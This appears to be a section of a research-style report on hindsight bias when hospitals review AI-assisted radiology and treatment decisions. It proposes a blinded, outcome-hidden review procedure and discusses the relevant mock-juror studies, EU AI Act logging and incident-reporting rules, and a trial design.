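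In the example, how much a reviewer can learn from one miss depends on how many cleared scans the hospital asks radiologists to read in full. Suppose the hospital asks for one in ten, and a full reading finds 63% of the abnormalities that the AI misses. A radiologist who follows this rule will catch 0.1 × 0.63, or about 6%, of the wrong clearances and accept the other 94%, while a colleague who never checks will accept all of them. A reviewer who initially thought it equally likely that the radiologist followed the rule or never checked should raise the probability of never checking only from 50% to 52% after one miss. If the rule was to read every cleared scan in full, the same miss would raise it to 73%.

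In the breast screening data in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, an AI system would have cleared 85,220 examinations, of which 223 involved cancer, or about 1 in 380. Radiologists working in the ordinary way had caught 141 of those cancers (63%) and missed the other 82, so a full reading would still have missed more than a third of the cancers that the AI missed. The AI would also have left for human reading 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed.

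Before attributing the missed abnormality to inattention, a reviewer would need to know:

- how often the hospital expected radiologists to check cleared scans, and whether their workload allowed it;
- how often this radiologist checked the other 199;
- how many colleagues would have noticed the abnormality without knowing it was there;
- whether anything about this patient or scan, such as a worrying symptom or a poor image, was a reason to check it.

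Checking as often as expected would also take time. If a full reading takes five minutes, radiologists would spend nearly 17 hours on average to reach one wrong clearance, and they might still miss the abnormality. A hospital could decide that this is worthwhile for a dangerous condition. But if it bought the system to avoid that work, it partly chose the low rate of checking.

Researchers can sometimes calculate a standard for monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to the way participants divide their attention and finds the strategy with the lowest penalty. In earlier data, participants whose automation was constant and highly reliable monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty. So Moray and Inagaki's argument does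 not rule out complacency, but evidence for it has to come from a record of how people monitored the system, not from a single missed signal.

Reviews also give a distorted picture of how well people use an AI system. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, define a "counterfactual miss" as a bad decision that someone would have avoided without the AI, and a "counterfactual hit" as a good decision that depended on the AI. In their invented example of cancer diagnosis, for every 1,000 patients, the AI leads clinicians to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. They assume that reviews document 80% of the counterfactual misses but only 1% of the counterfactual hits, because hospitals rarely investigate a correct diagnosis. Reviews would then record 8 counterfactual misses and an average of 0.25 counterfactual hits, a ratio of 32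 to 1, even though the AI helped two and a half times as often as it hurt.

A reviewer also has to guess what the clinician would have done without the AI. Lehner and Yeo expect overconfidence and hindsight bias to distort that guess, because experts who know about the AI's error may wrongly believe they would have avoided it. The reviewer may then conclude that the clinician deferred to the AI, even though the clinician might have missed the same abnormality without it.

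### Mock jurors and radiologists

Most of the experiments on these judgments use imaginary lawsuits. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, led a randomised experiment that the journal NEJM AI published in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. A control group read nothing about AI. The others read that the radiologist had used an AI system that either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some of them also learned the system's error rate. For the brain bleed, the university gives these results:

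| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and error rate stated | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overriding a correct AI than for missing the bleed without AI. If the AI had missed the bleed too, they were only slightly more lenient, unless they knew its error rate. The fall in judgments against the radiologist, from 56% to 50%, could easily be due to chance, since each of the five groups had at most about 260 people.

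Only part of the increase to 75% should be attributed to hindsight, because the radiologist saw the AI's warning before writing the report, and the warning was evidence at the time. But the radiologist could not know whether it was correct. Suppose that 120 of every 200 warnings from a system are false alarms. A warning then means a 40% chance of a bleed, which is a good reason to look again, but a radiologist who does so and sees nothing may reasonably decide that the warning is a false alarm. A juror who knows about the bleed will tend to see the same warning as clearly correct.

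The error rate that helped the radiologist in the table is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong, which is 1 in 200, or 0.5%, in the earlier example. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic when they learn it makes errors. This is a good explanation of the results for overriding the AI. In an interview with the medical news site AJMC (2026), Bernstein says that people who knew the error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI.

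The reminder that an AI can be wrong is a less natural explanation when the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed, because it might equally make people ask why the radiologist trusted the AI. In that case, a low false omission rate may help instead by showing that the radiologist had good reason to rely on the result. The expert's 5% figure may have helped the farmer in the flood story in the same way.

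Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged the case. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist overrode an AI's correct warning of a bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did.

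The 22-point difference is large, given that the final report, the AI's warning and the harm were the same. With a double reading, the share of critical jurors was close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the first experiment when no AI was involved. The study did not explore the reasons, according to Penn State. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for extra effort, or for forming an independent opinion. The separate first reading also gives a reviewer useful evidence of what the radiologist concluded without the AI. But AJMC points out that it is unknown whether a double reading reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality too, as in the 1-in-200 example.

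### Physicians who follow or reject treatment advice

Legal scholars had worried that physicians would increase their liability by following an AI system's advice to provide nonstandard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In the four scenarios, the AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed (Health Imaging, *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*). Participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. When the advice was nonstandard, whether the physician accepted it made no meaningful difference to their judgments.

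Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and 2024. They added German laypeople and physicians from four German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The case concerned the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. This is close to the more lenient "could" form of the substitution test. The table gives the average ratings, with higher ratings more favorable to the physician.

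| Participants | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Nonstandard advice accepted | Nonstandard advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American laypeople | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Among the Americans, rejecting standard advice lowered the rating by about 0.4 standard deviations. The two columns for nonstandard advice did not differ reliably in any group, but the tests could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more.

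Of the three groups, the physicians are the most like peer reviewers, and they were the most lenient. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians, like laypeople, consider both the AI's advice and standard care. The evidence that physicians do so is thin, because the effect of following the advice on their ratings did not differ significantly between standard and nonstandard care. The data fit about as well with a simpler rule, that it is reasonable to do what the hospital's AI recommends. A peer reviewer who followed that rule would be too lenient toward a physician who accepted advice plainly unsuitable for the patient.

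These results do not show that people generally judge physicians more harshly for trusting an AI that turns out to be wrong. Participants knew that the physician's decision had caused the patient's deterioration, even when the physician had followed the AI's advice, yet they rated accepting the advice as at least about as reasonable as rejecting it. The public may be less forgiving of institutions. Cambridge Judge Business School describes research in which people assigned more responsibility, and were more likely to take legal action, when a harmful event at a hospital involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor. The reaction was weaker when people learned that doctors worked interactively with the AI.

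### Outcome effects and untested remedies

Every patient in the lawsuit experiments came to harm, so the experiments show how the AI's advice and the clinician's response affect blame after a bad outcome, but not how much of the blame is due to the outcome itself. They also cannot fully separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the AI's accuracy, because a radiologist who overrides a warning and misses a bleed has overridden a correct warning. No published experiment appears to have compared how reviewers judge the same AI-assisted decision after a good outcome and after a bad one.

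The closest evidence concerns users' opinions of the AI. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people completed 40 memory trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid. When the aid was wrong, trust fell more if the final choice was also wrong.

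Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, but the experiment did not hold the decision constant. With only two pictures to choose from, a wrong recommendation led to a wrong final choice only when the person followed it. Users may have lost more trust in those cases because the aid had misled them, whereas in the others they had rejected its wrong advice. The participants were also judging a tool they had used themselves, while an incident reviewer judges another person's use of one.

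A direct test would be easier with treatment than with diagnosis. Reviewers could read a case in which an AI system recommended a drug with a known risk and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient would recover in half of the versions and die in the other half. Some reviewers would also read that experts later judged the recommendation sound or unsound on the evidence available at the time. Comparing the groups would show how much the patient's outcome and the experts' finding each changed reviewers' judgment of the physician.

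No published study appears to have tested a debiasing technique on reviews of AI-assisted decisions. Stating the AI's error rate and reading the scan twice both reduced blame, but neither experiment had a foresight group, meaning people who judged the case without knowing about the bleed. Nobody knows, therefore, whether the more lenient verdicts were closer to the ones such a group would have given or had become too lenient.

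The evidence for using these techniques on AI-assisted decisions therefore comes from other fields. It applies fairly directly to outcome-blinded review in radiology, where the file would only need to include the AI's result as well as the scan. It applies less directly to warnings and lists of alternatives, which had mixed results even in simpler cases. Reviewers in the earlier experiments had to set aside how a case ended, but not the later discovery that a source of advice had been right or wrong.

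## How could these techniques be built into reviews of AI-assisted decisions?

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024), a review of 100 experiments, distinguishes two ways to reduce bias. It uses "debiasing" in a narrow sense, for training, warnings and feedback that help people correct their own judgments. "Choice architecture" means changing the information or the task so that people can make less biased judgments without extra effort. In a hospital's reviews, warnings and lists of alternative outcomes are forms of debiasing, while ending the case file at the decision is choice architecture because it changes what the reviewer sees.

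Of the 100 experiments, 32 tested debiasing in the narrow sense, 62 tested choice architecture and six combined them. None compared the two approaches directly, so these experiments don't show which works better. The evidence on choice architecture comes from more realistic settings, with 35% of experiments run in the field, compared with 16% for debiasing. But the experiments covered more than 40 errors and biases, many of which have little in common with hindsight bias.

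### The procedure in eight steps

The procedure below uses both approaches. It is a proposal assembled from separate findings, not an established method. In the table, "direct" evidence means that an experiment found the step reduced the outcome's effect on judgments of a past decision or event.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. A coordinator freezes the record at the moment of the decision. | None of its own, but step 3 depends on it. |
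| 2. The file shows what the AI displayed and what staff then knew about its error rate. | Direct for a stated risk, in two short stories. Mock jurors were more lenient when they knew an AI's error rate, but may have become too lenient. |
| 3. The coordinator removes the outcome and any sign of whether the AI was right. | Direct for the outcome, in short written cases. None for the AI's correctness. |
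| 4. The coordinator mixes in files from cases that ended well. | Indirect. In New Zealand, such files revealed how often reviewers criticised readings from healthy babies. |
| 5. Reviewers rate the decision and answer set questions. | Weak. Structured questions did not reliably reduce hindsight bias in mock patent cases. |
| 6. The coordinator discloses the outcome and whether the AI was right. | Not a remedy. Professionals reread fetal tracings differently once they knew the blood results, so the first judgment must already be on record. |
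| 7. Reviewers name two other ways the case could have ended. | Direct but mixed. Similar tasks helped neuropsychologists and readers of two short stories, but not professional judges. |
| 8. Reviewers may revise their ratings, and must give a reason. | None. |

The questions in step 5 are mainly meant to record the reviewers' reasons before they learn the outcome. Reviewers list only two alternatives in step 7 because a longer list may backfire.

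### A wrong clearance, step by step

Suppose a 61-year-old woman has a chest X-ray, and the request form lists a five-week cough and weight loss. An AI system displays "no abnormality found", and the radiologist accepts the result after 14 seconds and reports the X-ray as normal. Eight months later, a new scan shows a lung tumour, and a small nodule is visible in the same place on the first image. The hospital's rule was to read in full one in ten cleared scans, plus any with a "worrying request", a phrase the rule did not define.

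The coordinator sets the cut-off at the minute the radiologist signed the report. The file contains the request form, the image, the AI's message, the hospital's rule and the number of scans waiting that morning. It also contains the hospital's most recent audit before that date, which found one wrong clearance in 200. The coordinator leaves out the later scan, the diagnosis, the patient's complaint and the AI vendor's analysis of the miss.

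Seven comparison files come from the same month. In four the radiologist accepted the AI's clearance, and in three they overrode its warning. All seven patients did well. At least one of the accepted clearances should involve a harmless nodule that the AI missed. Otherwise, a reviewer who found a nodule on a cleared scan would know which case had gone wrong.

AI-assisted decisions create a further difficulty. A reviewer who studies the image and finds the nodule has learned that the AI was wrong, even if nothing else in the file gives it away. That knowledge could make accepting the clearance look careless. The reviewers should therefore judge the decision to accept before they open the image. Five radiologists from another hospital first answer these questions about each accepted clearance:

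- What could the radiologist reasonably have expected to happen to this patient, and how likely was each possibility?
- Would you have read this scan in full?
- Which entry in the file, if any, would have prompted a competent colleague to do so?
- How reasonable was it to accept the AI's result, from 1 (clearly unreasonable) to 6 (clearly reasonable)?

They then open the image, write a report as they would in ordinary work, and guess how the case ended. The guesses help the coordinator check whether the file revealed the outcome.

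After collecting the answers, the coordinator tells the reviewers about the tumour and the AI's error. Each reviewer writes down two other ways the case could have ended. One might write that the scan could have been normal, like most cleared scans, or that the nodule could have been an old scar that never grew. They can then revise their ratings. The invented results might look like this:

| Reviewer | Would have read in full | Reported the nodule | First rating | Final rating | Reason for revision |
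|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | 5 | 5 | |
| B | No | No | 5 | 4 | "The form mentions weight loss" |
| C | No | Yes | 4 | 4 | |
| D | No | No | 5 | 5 | |
| E | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 | "The nodule is easy to see" |

Reviewers gave the disputed decision an average rating of 4.4 before they learned the outcome and 4.0 afterwards. They gave the four accepted clearances in the comparison files an average of 4.5, so the disputed decision did not stand out until they knew the outcome.

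The two revisions deserve different treatment. Reviewer E's reason concerns the image, but the question was whether to read the image in full, and E had already reported the nodule before revising the first rating. The only thing that has changed about the decision to accept is that it ended badly. Reviewer B's reason is the weight loss, which the radiologist could have read about at the time, so the coordinator gives the set to two new reviewers who don't know the outcome. If only one of them cites the weight loss without prompting, competent colleagues disagree about what counts as a worrying request, and the hospital needs to define it.

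Four of the five reviewers would also have accepted the clearance without a full reading, which is evidence in the radiologist's favour. Three of the five found the nodule when they read the scan in full. This suggests that the hospital's checking rule mattered more than the radiologist's ability to spot the nodule. But five readers are too few to settle it, because the true share of radiologists who would find the nodule could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

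### Records the review depends on

The coordinator needs a log of the interface as well as the AI's stored result. A stored result of "normal" does not show whether the radiologist saw a plain message, a confidence score or a coloured overlay, or how long the image was open. The log should also cover the other alerts from that shift, because a warning that follows 30 false alarms is less striking than one that appears alone. If the AI is a language model, the log should include the full exchange and any documents it retrieved, since the same question can produce a different answer later.

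The model's version and settings matter because vendors update their systems. If the current version marks the nodule when the hospital reruns the old image, that is not evidence that the radiologist saw a warning.

Performance figures need a date and the right form. Manufacturers often state sensitivity, the share of abnormal scans that a system flags, and specificity, the share of normal scans that it clears. The radiologist needed the false omission rate, which also depends on how common abnormalities are:

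share of clearances that are wrong = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 80% and 4% of patients have an abnormality. The formula gives 0.004 ÷ 0.772, so about 1 clearance in 200 is wrong. If 12% of patients with both a cough and weight loss have an abnormality, and the system performs equally well on them, the figure is 0.012 ÷ 0.716, or about 1 in 60. The clearance was more than three times as likely to be wrong for this patient as the audit figure implied. If nobody at the hospital had calculated this, the reviewers should judge the radiologist by the 1-in-200 figure, and the hospital should publish separate figures for patients with worrying symptoms.

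European law will guarantee only some of these records. The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and their instructions must state the expected accuracy. But it lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. A hospital that wants a record of what its radiologists saw should require one in the purchase contract.

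Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The tumour in the example was found after eight months. A hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted them two months earlier. Keeping the logs as long as the scans would be safer, where data protection law allows.

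The coordinator should note in the file which records are missing. If nobody knows whether the AI displayed a confidence score, reviewers can rate the decision twice, once assuming it did and once assuming it did not. If the two ratings differ much, reviewers cannot determine whether the radiologist was at fault. A vendor may be able to run an archived version of the AI on the original image, but the coordinator should label the result a reconstruction. If no error rate was available at the time, the coordinator should tell reviewers so and not give them a figure calculated later. Reviewers should not hold missing logs against a radiologist who had no control over them.

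### Individual assessment, learning and liability

The full procedure suits assessing an individual, where the main question is whether the decision was reasonable. NHS England restricts its "being fair" tool to cases in which a patient safety review has raised concerns about someone's conduct or fitness to practise. Managers could use the blinded reviewers' answers about what they would have done for the tool's substitution test.

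A review for system learning under NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2024) should leave out the rating of how reasonable the decision was. The framework, which is mandatory for services under the NHS Standard Contract, excludes activities that apportion blame or determine culpability, preventability or the cause of death, and it requires responses with other aims to be entirely separate. Reviewers can still ask colleagues what they would have done and which information they would have noticed.

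The framework also allows hospitals to study several incidents together. For an AI system, a hospital could compare a year's wrong clearances with a random sample of correct ones, and would learn more about the checking rule than it could from one case.

Hindsight can still affect which cases the framework covers. It requires an investigation when staff think a death was more likely than not due to problems in care, and they make that judgment knowing the patient died. NHS England is updating the framework's response standards and training, according to its reply in *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, a report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigation body. The new training could include practice with blinded files.

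In a liability case, blinded first ratings could help an expert explain to the court what colleagues would have done. Hospitals should get legal advice before they start, because a court may be able to order them to hand over the ratings and the log of revisions.

### Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act

The review must not delay legally required reports. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or certain other serious incidents.

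A panel of reviewers will often need longer than that. The Act permits an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, so someone outside the panel can report what happened while the reviewers work. That person needs to know the outcome to assess the link. The provider must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve the version the radiologist used.

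The dates changed in 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains, but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 73 |
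| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until the later dates. The reporting duty therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Even without such changes, those intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

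For medical devices, the Act requires these reports only for breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. An injury caused by a missed tumour would be reported under the separate rules for medical devices. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how Article 73 should fit with other reporting systems.

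### AI tools as helpers

A language model could help prepare files by removing names and finding passages that staff wrote after the decision. The safest approach is to cut the record by time first and give the model only the earlier part, because it cannot reveal an outcome it never received. The model should delete or mark passages rather than rewrite them, since a new summary could change the emphasis. A person should compare the result with the original, because removing a fact the radiologist saw would change the decision under review.

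To help test the file, the model could also read all eight files in a new session and guess which one led to harm. If it picks the disputed file much more often than one time in eight across many such sets, the files may contain clues to the outcome, although some of these may be real danger signs.

Hospitals have begun to use AI to draft incident reports. Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026) evaluated one such system in *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*. Nursing supervisors at Singapore General Hospital described falls and medication incidents aloud. The system turned their accounts into structured drafts and marked any missing information, and the supervisors had to check and complete each draft before submitting it.

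Two reviewers compared 75 reports from this system with 75 that supervisors had written by hand before its introduction. An independent data handler removed identifying details so the reviewers would not know how each report had been produced. The average completeness score rose from 11.8 to 13.6, and the average writing quality score from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5.

The headings in the AI-assisted drafts could have revealed their origin, so the data handler converted 60 of the reports to plain paragraphs and the reviewers scored them again. The advantage in completeness stayed about the same, but the adjusted advantage in quality was 0.25 points, compared with 0.53 in the full set. Scores for fairness and balance did not differ significantly in this round. The same method would help a coordinator hide which files in a mixed set came from an incident investigation.

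These results do not show that the AI-assisted reports were more accurate. The system kept no recordings, so the reviewers could not compare a report with what the supervisor had said. Supervisors chose whether to use the system, and recorded use covered only about 40% of eligible reports. The completeness checklist and the system's prompts followed the same World Health Organization model, which probably favoured the AI-assisted reports.

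More complete reports are useful for learning, but they could make hindsight bias worse. The supervisors described the outcome and suspected causes along with the events, and the bias tends to grow as an explanation becomes more coherent. Such reports are therefore better suited to investigators looking for causes than to blinded reviewers. The markers for missing information are worth copying in blinded files, because they stop reviewers from filling gaps with what they assume happened.

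A hospital might also want a language model to rate decisions. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many judgments made with hindsight, so the hospital should first test whether knowing the outcome changes the model's ratings. It could prepare three versions of each of 40 files, one with a good outcome, one with a bad outcome and one with no outcome, and have the model rate each version several times in separate sessions. If the ratings vary with the outcome, the hospital should give the model only blinded files.

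This test is easier to run on a model than on people, because a model without stored memory retains nothing about the other versions from earlier sessions. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Even a model with no outcome effect could rate care inaccurately, so its ratings should not replace colleagues' ratings.

### Costs and objections

The main resource required is staff time. Suppose the coordinator and a technician need ten hours to assemble the logs and eight files, and each reviewer spends ten minutes on a file. Five reviewers would together need 6.7 hours for the first stage and perhaps 1.3 hours after disclosure. Two new reviewers, if a revision requires them, would add 2.7 hours. The total is about 21 hours, of which nearly 11 are radiologists' time.

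The same 11 hours would be enough for full readings of about 130 cleared scans, at five minutes each. If the AI wrongly clears one scan in 200 and a reader has a 63% chance of finding what it missed, these readings would catch about 0.4 abnormalities on average. A hospital that cares mainly about preventing harm may reasonably prefer to use the time that way. The full procedure is easier to justify when someone's career depends on the result. For routine learning, a hospital could put several disputed cases in one set and use the same comparison files for all of them.

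Patients and families may object that hiding the tumour from reviewers protects the radiologist, so the hospital should explain before the review starts that the reviewers will learn about it later and that both sets of ratings will stay on record. It should also explain that a blinded panel can produce stronger criticism than an ordinary one, because nobody can dismiss its low ratings as hindsight. The hospital should answer the family's questions about the outcome separately.

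Reviewers do not see the AI's mistake in the first stage, though it is also evidence of how reliable the system is. How much it changes the estimated error rate depends on the earlier data. If an audit had found 50 wrong clearances in 10,000, one more would raise the rate only from 0.50% to 0.51%. If it had found one in 100, a second would raise the rate from 1% to about 2%. A mistake by a new system with little earlier data can therefore be good evidence that the hospital should use it differently. But the radiologist could not have used that evidence, because the decision came before anyone knew about the mistake.

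A harder problem is that reviewers may read the scans more carefully than they would on a busy morning. This could inflate their detection rate and make the radiologist look worse by comparison. The comparison files can be used to check how often reviewers raise false alarms, but not how many abnormalities they would miss under pressure. The sub-rosa approach would avoid this problem, but few hospitals could use it.

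### A trial of the procedure

A trial should measure the final ratings reviewers give after they learn the outcome. Their first ratings would make the procedure look successful whether or not it works, because reviewers of the same case have identical files at that stage and the outcome cannot affect their answers. Once they learn the outcome, it can still affect their conclusions and the action they recommend.

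The trial could use eight written cases in which a physician accepts or rejects an AI system's treatment advice. The cases would differ in whether the patient recovers or dies, whether experts later judge the advice right or wrong, and whether the physician's decision is sound or poor, with each combination occurring once. Treatment cases are better than missed diagnoses here because the patient's outcome and the AI's correctness can vary separately. The researchers would rotate the combinations across reviewers so that every case appears with each combination.

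They would then randomly assign physicians who review colleagues' work to one of three groups:

- **Ordinary review:** they read the whole case, including the ending, and rate the decision.
- **Changing the reviewer:** they also read the ending first, but answer the set questions and name two alternatives before rating.
- **Combined procedure:** they follow all the steps, with the eight cases serving as one another's comparison files.

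Comparing the second and third groups would begin to fill the gap that Fasolo and colleagues found. The trial should also check whether reviewers still rate sound decisions well above poor ones, because a procedure that made reviewers lenient about every decision could shrink the outcome effect and still be useless for assessing anyone's decisions.

Suppose the endings shift ordinary reviewers' ratings by 0.8 standard deviations and the combined procedure halves this. If each reviewer rated only one case, comparing two groups would take 784 people by the earlier formula. Eight cases per reviewer reduce the number greatly, because each person's ratings of four good endings and four bad ones can be compared. If any two ratings by the same reviewer correlate at 0.3, the number needed in each group is approximately:

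*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − 0.3) × (¼ + ¼) ÷ 0.4² ≈ 35

Three groups would need 105 reviewers in total. Recruiting about 150 would allow for dropouts and for reviewers who differ in how strongly outcomes sway them.

If the procedure worked on written cases, hospitals could randomly assign real incidents to ordinary review or the combined procedure. This second trial could measure how many hours the reviews take, how often reviewers identify the disputed file, and whether two separate panels reach the same conclusion about a case. It could not measure the outcome effect in the same way, because researchers cannot choose how real cases end.
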